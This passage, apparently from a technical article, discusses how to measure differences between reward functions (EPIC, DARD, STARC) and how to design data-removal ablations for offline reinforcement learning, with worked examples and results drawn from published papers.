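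Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ equals $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. It is harmless only if trajectories never end. When episodes end at different times, the leftover term depends on the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every step raises the return of a 10-step episode by 9.6 and that of a 100-step episode by 63.4, so the constant favours longer episodes. Shaping remains safe in such tasks if the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, but a constant shift fails this condition because its potential is nonzero everywhere.

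Skalse and colleagues show that, in tasks without endings, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, shaping, and changes that preserve the expected reward of each state-action pair. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that this last group includes any change to the reward of an impossible transition.

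### The EPIC distance

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance that ignores scale, constants and shaping. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation begins by putting each reward into a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and next state are drawn independently from chosen distributions of actions and states, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m(x)$ over the same distribution of states. The $m(s')$ term cancels the potential of $s'$, the $m(s)$ term cancels the potential of $s$, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

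Suppose a reward consists only of shaping, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a potential of 4 at $s$, 10 at $s'$ and 6 on average. The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $0.5\times10-4=1$. The average reward is $-7$ for leaving $s'$, $-1$ for leaving $s$, and $-3$ over all pairs of states. The canonical reward is $1-3.5+1+1.5=0$, which is correct because shaping alone makes no policy better than another.

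The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. This removes any difference in scale. The distance is then

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives an EPIC distance of 0.22, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. Unrelated rewards have a correlation near zero, which gives a distance of about 0.71, and the negated true reward has a distance of 1. The distance rises steeply as the correlation first drops below 1, so a correlation of 0.99 already gives 0.07. A placeholder reward that is zero or constant has no EPIC distance, because its canonical form is zero everywhere and its correlation with any other reward is undefined.

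Because EPIC ignores constants added to the reward, two rewards at distance zero can also have different optimal policies in tasks like Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode. For such tasks, researchers should also report the shift in average reward per step, after putting both rewards on the same scale.

### The choice of transitions

The distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute the correlation. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze where a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. The last column gives the average true return, over nine seeds, of policies trained on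 each reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert transitions, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than either learned model, yet it produced a far worse policy. The random policy rarely gets past the wall, and the expert goes straight to the goal. The mixture gets past the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the false goal often enough for the error to affect the measured distance. Similarly, if a relabelled reward is wrong in a region with few logged transitions, a distance computed only on the log would probably miss the error.

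The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC has the same dependence. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. The return lost under $R_A$ by following $\pi_B$ instead of $\pi_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$K$ is the largest ratio between how often either policy makes a transition at any one time step and how often the chosen distribution contains it. It resembles a concentrability coefficient, but applies to the data used for measuring rather than training. If the chosen distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes, $K$ is infinite and a small distance guarantees nothing. Every distance in an ablation should therefore be computed on the same fixed set of transitions. If researchers measure on whatever remains in the log after each deletion, the deletion changes the measurement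 as well as the reward.

Opinions differ on how well the distance predicts a policy's quality. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which follows rewards through repeated redesign, found almost no relation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward and the benchmark score. The pooled rank correlations were −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on simulated control tasks, though they reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. The distances came from 1,024 transitions by a competent policy, the kind of narrow sample on which Mirage looked harmless. Rewards also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Designers often add shaping to make learning easier, so a distance that ignores shaping cannot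 capture that difference.

### Impossible transitions, DARD and STARC

EPIC's canonical form averages over every pairing of states, including pairs that no single action connects. If a reward network is given a transition in which a robot jumps across the room in one step, the number it returns is close to arbitrary, because the network's training data contained nothing like that.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tested EPIC, a distance between reward functions, in a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls. They fitted a reward model to a shaped version of the true reward, and policies trained on the model did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward directly. Yet on transitions from random actions, the model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as an unrelated reward's. In a second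 task, where a robot arm reaches for a target, EPIC distances ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The distance was 0.165 for a preference-based reward whose policy earned 33, and 0.182 for a regression-based reward whose policy earned 82.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces the independent draws with predictions from a transition model:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m_T(s')-m_T(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(X,A,Y)\right]$$

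Here $m_T(x)$ is the average reward for leaving $x$ when the transition model supplies the next state. In the last term, $A$ is a random action, $X$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $Y$ is a state that could follow $s'$. The rewards in the formula now belong to possible transitions, except in the last term, where $Y$ follows $s'$ but may not follow $X$. Even those transitions are usually close to possible ones. DARD gave the well-fitted model in the bouncing-balls task a distance of 0.028, and it ranked the two robot-arm rewards correctly. It works poorly when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, as with a reward based on distance to a goal. Neighbouring transitions then have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the reward model dominate the comparison.

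Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no proven bound on lost return and that impossible transitions can still affect the distance it computes. They also criticise EPIC's bound because it scales with the size of the reward rather than with the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. If that gap is tiny, a loss that is small relative to the reward's size may be as large as the whole gap.

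Their STARC metrics (STAndardised Reward Comparison) canonicalise each reward, divide it by its size and measure the distance between the results. One of their canonical forms is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under any fixed policy $\pi$. The result is the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better it is than what $\pi$ would do on average in that state. A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. In finite environments, the distance also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, as a share of the gap between best and worst returns. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC.

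Estimating STARC from samples is less reliable. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, when the correct distance is zero. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false goal, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order is right, but an estimate of 0.90 in this task means no substantive change. An ablation that uses a sampled distance should include a shaped copy of the reward as a baseline for no substantive change.

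In offline work, researchers have to estimate both DARD's transition model and STARC's value function from the log. They should fit each once, on the full log, and reuse it for every comparison. For STARC, the behaviour policy is a convenient choice of $\pi$, because researchers can estimate its values from the log without guessing about unlogged actions.

Sometimes only the recorded rewards are available, and the rewards for other transitions can't be computed. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC's usual estimate then performs badly. Its experiment used eight states and a reward made of a constant plus random shaping, so the canonical reward should always be zero. It was zero when every transition was recorded, but its standard deviation across 1,000 simulations was 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and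 7.36 with about 77% missing. The estimate divides each sum by the number of transitions that full coverage would give, so missing rewards in effect count as zeros and the shaping potentials no longer cancel.

The paper's own distance, SRRD, averages over the transitions in the data and adds terms to cancel most of the leftover shaping. On a 20-by-20 grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did little better than a plain correlation at recognising that two rewards were equivalent, and SRRD did much better. The paper does not test whether SRRD predicts the return of trained policies.

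Another option is to compare how two rewards rank whole trajectories, which involves no impossible transitions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, because training policies for its long tasks would have taken too many resources. Shaping can distort comparisons of returns when trajectories start in different states, because $\Phi(s_0)$ then varies. Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards when they correlated episode returns in a task with random starts. Comparing only trajectories with similar starting states reduces the problem, although a thinned log may contain few such trajectories.

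### Reporting the distance by region

A single distance for the whole log can hide the effect of a deletion. If the deleted region held 2% of the transitions, a large change there would barely affect the overall correlation. Reporting the distance separately on three fixed sets of transitions is better: those that stayed in the log, those that the ablation removed, and those that were never in it. A change on the retained transitions means the deletion affected predictions elsewhere. A change on the removed transitions measures how well the model generalises to the deleted region. Researchers can collect the never-logged set by running other policies in a simulator, where the true reward is also available for comparison.

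The correlation within a region does not change when every reward in that region rises by the same amount. Suppose three removed transitions have canonical rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under the original model and 5, 6 and 7 under the refitted one. The correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, although a policy trained on the refitted reward may now seek out that region. Researchers should therefore match the scales of the two rewards on the retained transitions, then report the average shift in each of the other regions. The shift is also informative where a sparse reward is zero throughout a region, because the correlation is undefined there.

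Ensemble disagreement should be reported with these figures. It is the standard deviation of the predictions from several reward models trained on the same labels with different random starting weights. The models' rewards may differ in scale or by a constant, so they need the same canonical form and scale before the comparison. High disagreement in the removed region suggests that the labels no longer determine the reward there. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that they still do, because models that share labels and architecture can all make the same mistake.

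### Measuring the change in the policy

Let $\pi_1$ be the policy trained on the full log and $\pi_2$ the policy trained on the thinned one. The change in true return, $J(\pi_2)-J(\pi_1)$, says whether the new policy is worse, but not whether it behaves differently. Action disagreement measures how often the two policies would choose differently in the states that $\pi_1$ visits:

$$\sum_s d^{\pi_1}(s)\cdot\frac12\sum_a\left|\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_2(a\mid s)\right|$$

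where $d^{\pi_1}(s)$ is the share of its time that $\pi_1$ spends in state $s$. Without this weighting, disagreements in states that neither policy reaches would count as much as any other. The change in occupancy compares where the policies actually go and what they do there:

$$\frac12\sum_{s,a}\left|d^{\pi_1}(s,a)-d^{\pi_2}(s,a)\right|$$

Action disagreement and change in occupancy both run from 0 to 1, but they can differ greatly. For example, two policies might each take 50 steps from the same junction, where one turns left and the other right, and then both walk straight ahead. If every step counts equally, action disagreement is 2%, because the policies differ at one step in 50. The change in occupancy is 100%, because they have no state-action pair in common. If both paths lead to the goal in the same number of steps, the true return is unchanged. With continuous states, researchers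 have to group similar states before computing occupancy, and they should report how they grouped them.

### Scoring each policy under each reward

The four-run design separates the effect of the reward from that of the transition data, but it requires extra training. Researchers can run a simpler check without more training by using the two policies that the ablation has already produced. Return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so one set of simulator runs per policy is enough to score that policy under any number of rewards. To make the scores comparable, researchers can rescale each reward so that a random policy scores 0 and a fixed reference policy scores 100. In tasks that never end, this also removes the effect of shaping, which adds the same amount to every policy's expected return. The scores below are invented.

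| Reward used for scoring | Policy from full log | Policy from thinned log |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 90 | 60 |
| Reward fitted on full log | 92 | 58 |
| Reward fitted on thinned log | 70 | 88 |

Each row compares the policies under one reward, and each column compares the rewards on one policy. In this example, under the reward refitted to the thinned log, the new policy scores 88 and the original policy scores 70. The policy learner therefore succeeded in optimising the refitted reward, but that reward defined a different task. If the new policy had scored 60 and the original 91, the new policy would have been worse even under the reward it was trained on, and the more likely explanation would be the missing transitions or the pessimism they caused. The score of 70 is somewhat uncertain, because the original policy may pass through the deleted region, where the refitted reward is a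 guess.

Cross-scoring can also fail to reveal a changed reward. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user ranks three states A, B, C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A in either case, so its behaviour doesn't show the difference. If an ablation then removes the route to A, a pessimistic learner will choose C, the user's last choice, because of an error that was already in the learned reward.

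### Subsamples and seeds

When researchers thin a log at random, the result depends on which transitions happened to survive and on the random seed used in training. Suppose they draw 5 subsamples and train 5 seeds on each. If the true return has a standard deviation of 8 between subsamples and 10 between seeds on the same subsample, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{5}+\frac{10^2}{25}}=\sqrt{16.8}\approx 4.1$$

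Treating the 25 runs as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{(64+100)/25}\approx 2.6$, which is too small because the five runs on each subsample share whatever was unusual about it. Averaging the results across seeds within each subsample, then computing the standard error from the five averages, gives the correct value.

Adding seeds does not reduce the standard error much, since it is still 3.6 with 50 seeds on each of the 5 subsamples (250 runs). Drawing 25 subsamples and training one seed on each lowers it to 2.6 with the same number of runs as the original design, 25. But with only one seed per subsample, you cannot tell how much of the spread comes from training, so it is worth training extra seeds on a few of the subsamples.

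Comparing a thinned log with a matched-size control roughly doubles the variance. If each side has five subsamples and a standard error of 4.1, the difference has a standard error of 5.8. The difference must then reach about 13 points before a 95% interval excludes zero. When the ablation deletes one particular region, there is only one possible thinned log, so subsampling noise affects only the control.

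A fitted reward adds another source of variation because the reward model has its own seed. If researchers train 25 policies on a single fitted model, any peculiarity of that model affects all 25. Wulfe and colleagues avoided this by repeating the whole procedure five times, from data collection to evaluation. With an existing log, researchers can repeat everything except the data collection, so their error bars leave out the variation between logs that the same behaviour policy might have produced.

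### Measuring without a simulator

For hospital records and many other logs, nobody can run the finished policy to see how it does. Researchers then estimate its return from the log, which is called off-policy evaluation. One common method gives each logged trajectory a weight according to how much more likely the new policy was to produce its actions than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$:

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

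where $G_i$ is the return of trajectory $i$. Weak overlap between the policies produces large weights and high variance even for single decisions, as *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) notes, and over many steps the ratios multiply. If the new policy always takes one action and the behaviour policy took it half the time, only one 10-step trajectory in 1,024 matches on average, and it gets a weight of 1,024.

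The effective sample size shows how much data the estimate really rests on:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a log has 1,000 trajectories. Ten of them resemble the new policy, and each has a weight of 50 and a return of 90. The other 990 each have a weight of 0.5 and a return of 40. The effective sample size is about 39, and the estimated return is 65. If an ablation deletes the ten heavily weighted trajectories, the estimate falls to 40, even though the policy and the formula for the weights are unchanged.

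The effective sample size rises from 39 to 990 because the remaining weights are all equal, so the usual warning sign disappears even though the log has lost its best evidence about this policy. The average weight is a useful second check. It should be close to 1 when the log is a fair sample from the behaviour policy, and here it drops from about 1 to 0.5. Researchers should set aside part of the log before the ablation, delete data only from the rest, and evaluate every policy on the part they set aside.

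Other methods fit a value function or a transition model and use it to estimate the return, and doubly robust methods combine such a model with weights. A fitted value function gives an estimate even for actions that never appear in the log, and there are no extreme weights to show that the estimate is extrapolated. Bounds on the unlogged rewards can make that uncertainty explicit. All these methods also need rewards for the logged transitions. If only relabelled rewards are available, off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's return under those rewards, so errors in them carry over to the estimate.

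## Removing trajectories and cutting out regions of state space

Researchers can shrink a log by removing trajectories at random or by deleting its data from one region of the state space. Random removal mainly lowers density, while regional removal can take state-action pairs out of the support. Regional removal also makes the log smaller, so researchers need to compare it with a random removal of the same size to find out how much of the loss in performance comes from size alone.

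### Random removal

Removing trajectories at random cuts visits to every region by about the same proportion, but a small sample can lose a rare region entirely. If 1% of trajectories enter a region, a random sample of 100 trajectories misses it with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, and a sample of 500 misses it with probability 0.007. Most logs have more than one rare region, and if there are ten, each visited by a different 1% of trajectories, a sample of 100 loses at least one about 99% of the time. Researchers should count the remaining visits to each region before attributing a drop in the score to lower density.

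It also matters whether researchers remove whole trajectories or single transitions. Suppose ten trajectories pass through a corridor of ten cells, one step per cell, and they keep 10% of the log. If they sample whole trajectories, the probability of keeping at least one of the ten is 0.65, and one is enough to link the two ends of the corridor. If they sample single transitions, they will almost certainly keep some corridor data, but the chance of keeping at least one copy of every step is only about 1.4%. A neural network can often fill in a missing step from neighbouring states, but methods that add up rewards along a trajectory can't use the fragments at all. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati, 2026) removes whole episodes so that the steps stay in sequence. However, a tenth of the trajectories usually contains fewer distinct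 situations than a tenth of the transitions drawn from all of them.

To see how the score changes with the amount of data, researchers can use nested subsets. They shuffle the trajectories once and keep the first 50%, then the first 20%, then the first 10%, so each subset contains all the smaller ones. If the score drops between 20% and 10%, they can inspect the trajectories removed at that step. With independent samples, the 20% subset might by chance lack a region that the 10% subset includes, and the score could then rise as the data shrink. However, a region lost from one nested subset is also missing from every smaller one, so researchers should repeat the procedure with several shuffles and treat each complete curve as one observation when they compute error bars.

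### When less data does as well

A smaller log doesn't always produce a worse policy. Roy and colleagues trained TD3+BC on a random 20% of the episodes in D4RL's locomotion logs. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reports TD3+BC's scores on the full logs.

| Log | Full log | 20% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Hopper medium | 59.3 | 68.1 |
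| Walker2d medium | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Hopper random | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Walker2d random | 1.6 | 7.9 |

The two columns come from different papers, and Roy and colleagues report no runs on the full logs and no standard deviations, so the small gains may not be real. The absence of any large loss is more credible, because each log comes from a single policy that repeats much the same behaviour for a million steps, and a fifth of the log still contains 200,000 transitions.

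Adding data can even lower the score. In the same study, one baseline was retrained on a mixture of the original data and extra transitions collected by acting at random in the simulator. The score fell from 56.0 to 38.6 on one AntMaze log (umaze-diverse) and from 58.1 to 51.3 on another (medium-play). The extra transitions made the dataset larger and probably broader, but they also diluted the purposeful behaviour.

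The full log may be the wrong baseline for a coverage ablation. Suppose a policy scores 70 when trained on the full log, 65 after a regional cut, and 75 after a random removal of the same size. The regional cut lowers the score by 5 points relative to the full log but by 10 relative to the random removal, which is the fairer comparison because it leaves an equally small log.

### What a matched-size control has to match

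The control should remove the same number of transitions as the regional cut, because trajectories that enter the region may be longer or shorter than average. It should also remove them in the same way. If the regional cut shortens 200 trajectories and the control deletes 50 whole ones, the control leaves more trajectories intact, and the comparison mixes the effect of where data is missing with the effect of breaking up trajectories. A better control shortens 200 randomly chosen trajectories by similar amounts.

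Removing the same number of trajectories at random doesn't control for their quality. A region near the goal appears mostly in successful trajectories, so deleting every trajectory that enters it might remove 40 of the log's 50 successes, while randomly deleting the same number, a tenth of the log, removes about 5. The policy might then get worse because it has fewer good examples, regardless of which region they covered. Researchers can check this with a second control that removes trajectories with similar returns from elsewhere. If every success passes through the region, this control is impossible, but they can instead cut a region that is visited equally often and that successful trajectories don't enter.

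The number of training updates should stay fixed too. Roy and colleagues scale it with the size of the log, so for TD3+BC a log with a tenth of the transitions gets a tenth of the updates. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but a drop in the score could then reflect shorter training.

### How to cut out a region

Researchers should choose the region before they train on the thinned log, define it by coordinates that others can reproduce, and record what share of the transitions and trajectories it affects. In a maze, a rectangle on the floor is a natural choice. In locomotion tasks a region is harder to define, since cutting a range of one joint angle removes part of every stride. For this reason, Roy and colleagues cut regions only in the mazes and used random removal for the walking robots.

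The next choice is how much of each affected trajectory to delete. Suppose a 300-step trajectory enters the region after step 100 and leaves it 20 steps later. Deleting the whole trajectory removes 300 transitions, truncating it at the first entry removes 200, and cutting out only the part inside the region removes 20. The last option isolates the region best because it keeps the data from beyond it. Truncation can remove much more than researchers intend. If every trajectory reaches the goal through the region, truncating at the first entry also deletes the goal and any reward for reaching it.

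Cutting out the middle of a trajectory leaves two pieces that have to be stored as separate trajectories. Some programs take each transition's next state from the following row. If the researchers delete 20 rows and leave the rest as one trajectory, such a program joins the last state before the region to the first state after it. The data then contains a single action that appears to jump the whole gap, which is the evidence the cut was supposed to remove.

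A test of complete removal should delete every transition that starts or ends inside the region. Keeping transitions that start outside and end inside would leave evidence of how to enter it.

After cutting out a region, researchers retrain everything that used the deleted data, including the reward model if there is one, and do the same for the control. They then score both policies with the true reward and check how often each one enters the region, because a low score means something different if the policy stops at the edge than if it enters and gets lost.

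### Time-outs and terminal states

A truncated trajectory ends at an artificial boundary, and the learner has to treat that end differently from a real one. Each logged transition carries a flag $d$, which is 1 if the episode truly ended there and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues write the target for the value of a state as

$$y=r+\gamma(1-d)\,V(s')$$

When $d$ is 1, the target includes no future value, which is correct if a robot has fallen over and the episode has ended. If researchers cut a trajectory and set $d$ to 1, the learner is trained as if the task ended at the edge of the deleted region. They should instead mark the cut as a time-out, which keeps $d$ at 0, so the target still includes an estimate of future value.

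The damage from a wrong flag depends on the reward. Suppose the last state before the cut is 50 steps from the goal and $\gamma=0.99$.

| Reward | Correct value | Value with a false terminal flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on reaching the goal, 0 otherwise | 0.61 | 0 |
| −1 for every step until the goal | −39.5 | −1 |

With the first reward, the states leading to the goal appear to have no value, so the policy has no incentive to approach the gap. With the second, the step cost, the edge of the gap appears to be the best state nearby because the costs seem to stop there. The error also spreads backwards along the trajectory. Under the step cost, a state ten steps earlier gets a value of −10.5 instead of −45.3, so the policy may head for the gap from some distance away.

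Relabelled rewards make this worse because rewards fitted to preferences can include an arbitrary constant at every step. A wrong flag can therefore make the policy avoid the cut under one fitted reward and seek it out under another, even if both reward models fit the recorded preferences equally well. A researcher who saw only the two policies might conclude that the missing data had changed the reward model.

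A time-out flag makes the learner use its estimate of $V(s')$, but it doesn't replace the missing data. The log may contain no transition that leaves $s'$, in which case the estimate comes from other trajectories nearby or from the network's extrapolation. A method that stores a separate value for each state would leave $V(s')$ at its initial value. If that value were zero, correctly flagging the cut as a time-out would give the same result as wrongly flagging it as a termination.

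### Detours and bottlenecks

What the test can measure depends on whether there is a route around the removed region. Suppose the shortest path takes 60 steps through a doorway, and a detour that avoids it takes 100. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma=0.99$, removing the doorway data lowers the best return the data support from 0.55 to 0.37. A good learner should still reach the goal every time by taking the detour. A learner that fails has missed a solution contained in the remaining data.

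If every route to the goal passes through a doorway that has been cut from the dataset, no learner can work out how to reach the goal from the remaining data alone. The concentrability coefficient is infinite for every successful policy, so a learner that succeeds must have generalised into the gap. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether that generalisation was justified.

Researchers can find out which case they have before training. They divide the state space into cells, link two cells if the thinned log contains a transition from one to the other, and look for a path from the start to the goal. Large cells can hide narrow gaps, so they should try several sizes. A robot may still be unable to follow a path through the cells, because two trajectories may cross the same patch of floor with the legs in incompatible positions.

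The result of this check applies only to the reward used. A region away from the routes to the original goal may contain the only route to a relabelled goal, so researchers have to repeat the check whenever relabelling moves the goal.

### Cutting the only way to the goal

Li and colleagues deleted the AntMaze data from two strips of floor on the only route to the goal, which removed about a tenth of each dataset. Each strip measured 9 by 2 units in the medium maze and 10.5 by 2 in the large maze. They then compared existing learners with their own method, DOGE, which lets the policy take actions that aren't in the dataset as long as they stay close to ones that are. DOGE trains a network to estimate the distance between any action and the dataset's actions, then limits the average distance for the policy's actions.

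The table gives scores before and after the cut. In AntMaze, they amount to the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

| AntMaze log | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
| medium-diverse | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| large-play | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| large-diverse | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

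CQL and IQL lost at least 84% of their score on every log, and DOGE lost between 48% and 60%. TD3+BC scored 0 on all four logs both before and after the cut, so its scores don't measure the effect of the missing data.

DOGE's advantage after the cut is somewhat uncertain. On medium-play its standard deviation was 27.3. If that figure comes from five runs, as the full-log scores do, its 23-point lead over IQL is less than two standard errors. But DOGE was ahead on all four logs, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The wide spread also means that some runs crossed the gaps far more often than others, although all had the same data.

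In a further experiment, Li and colleagues deleted only one strip. DOGE's total over the four logs fell from 242.8 to 142.3 with one strip missing and to 110.4 with both missing. The two strips cover equal areas, but removing the first caused about three quarters of the drop, so the loss evidently doesn't grow in proportion to the area removed.

The study has no matched-size control, so it can't rule out that removing any tenth of the log would have had the same effect. Roy and colleagues' results make that unlikely. They removed or truncated trajectories that entered chosen rectangles of their mazes, then removed further episodes at random, until only 7–10% of each navigation log remained. IQL still scored 58.1 on medium-play and 62.1 on medium-diverse, compared with 10.2 and 7.6 after Li and colleagues removed a tenth of the log. The two papers used different releases of the logs, so the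 scores aren't strictly comparable. But the difference is very large, and the smaller datasets gave the higher scores. The most likely explanation is that a usable route survived the heavier pruning but not the lighter one.

### When the score is already at the floor

Roy and colleagues studied a different question, how well a little online interaction can make up for a poor dataset. They combined regional and random removal without running either alone, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the effect came from where they removed data and how much from the amount they removed. They also made easier and harder versions of each maze by removing less or more data. Their Maze2D results show a problem that affects many ablations.

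| Maze2D log | Pruned log only | With random exploration | With guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, easy | −4.2 | 59.6 | 156.7 |
| medium, hard | −3.7 | 41.8 | 150.7 |
| large, easy | −3.6 | 15.6 | 120.5 |
| large, hard | −2.0 | 5.3 | 109.1 |

In guided exploration, the agent often chose actions leading to states whose values were uncertain. In the pruned-log column, every policy scores slightly below 0, the score a random policy would get. The hard versions look no worse than the easy ones because the scores could not fall any further. Once the agents had collected more data, the hard versions scored lower than the easy ones with both kinds of exploration, as expected.

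Without runs on the unpruned logs, we can't tell how much of the failure came from the cuts. Keeping 7–10% of Maze2D-Medium's two million transitions leaves 140,000 to 200,000, and because the number of training updates scaled with the size of the log, the policy also got proportionally fewer updates. An ablation should start with a small cut and increase it, so that at least some scores fall between the full-log result and the floor.

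### Thinning a region without emptying it

A regional cut can also remove only some of the data in the region. Wang, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting Offline RL with Unlabeled Data*, removed 60% of the transitions within a range of states. The state-action pairs in the other 40% remain in the dataset's support. A count-based penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ would rise by a factor of about 1.6 on these pairs.

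Such a moderate change seems unlikely to destroy a policy. The paper's introduction says that TD3+BC's score on Walker2d falls from 93.21 to 2.68, but the results table doesn't support this. In the table, both scores come from training on the cut log. Ludor, the paper's own method built on TD3+BC, scores 93.21, and plain TD3+BC scores 2.68, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the cut.

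The paper has no TD3+BC run on an uncut log of the same size, so the effect of the cut on TD3+BC is unknown. The main runs started from a random 1% of the D4RL log, about 10,000 transitions, before part of a range was cut. Li and colleagues report 83.7 for TD3+BC on Walker2d medium, but they used the full log, which is a hundred times larger. Most of the difference between 83.7 and 2.7 could come from the reduction to 1%.

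Wang and colleagues also found that the share of data removed had only a marginal effect on the performance of Ludor, which has a second source of data. Its teacher network learns by imitation from 1% of an expert log, with no rewards. During training, Ludor repeatedly moves the policy's network weights a tenth of the way towards the teacher's. It also gives more weight to logged transitions whose actions resemble what the teacher would do.

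| Task | TD3+BC, 60% removed | Ludor, 40% removed | Ludor, 60% removed | Ludor, 80% removed | Teacher alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 31.9 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Hopper | 38.3 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 48.6 | 79.1 |
| Walker2d | 2.7 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 59.5 | 99.0 |
| AntMaze | 10.1 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

Between 60% and 80%, scores fell by 18 points on HalfCheetah, 39 on Hopper and 34 on Walker2d, which is more than "marginal". The word is a fair description of the results for AntMaze, and for Hopper and Walker2d between 40% and 60%. Where Ludor still scored well, the teacher is the likely reason. On Walker2d the teacher scored 99.0 without using the cut log, so Ludor's 93.2 is poor evidence that the cut log still had enough data.

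The paper's other tests support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues restricted the teacher's data to 60% of the state space, Ludor's score fell to 42.3 on Walker2d and 3.3 on HalfCheetah. The policy still depended on coverage, but much of it came from the second dataset. A coverage ablation has to count all data that reaches the policy, including pretraining data, or the thinned log may look more sufficient than it is.

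One of their experiments comes close to a matched-size comparison. On Hopper, they removed the most densely populated part of the log along each of the 11 state variables in turn, aiming to remove the same share each time. Ludor scored lowest (51.0) when the cut was along forward velocity and highest (87.2) when it was along the angle of the top of the body. Where the cut falls may well matter, but the standard deviations ran from 12 to 24, and comparing the best and worst of 11 results exaggerates the difference. They also give the share removed as 60% in one place and 30% in another.

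### Deleting the surroundings of the goal

Cutting out the region around the goal can remove the reward information as well as the route. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, deleted every state within 2.5 units of the goal from a large AntMaze log, an area slightly larger than the maze cell containing the goal. AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, so the remaining transitions all have the same reward and the log no longer shows where the goal is. The reward function hasn't changed, but the learner now effectively has a placeholder reward. Randomly removing the same amount of data would leave most of the rewarded transitions in the log, so the difference in performance between the two removals would reflect the loss of both the route and the reward signal.

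They made two more incomplete logs. In Maze2D, they removed the data around the goal. They also removed the data around two unrelated places, so that an agent looking for unfamiliar states wouldn't go straight to the goal. In a task where a robot hand must pick up a hammer and hit a nail, they cut every expert demonstration to its first 20 frames. Most of the shortened demonstrations end as the hand begins to grasp the hammer, and none reaches the nail.

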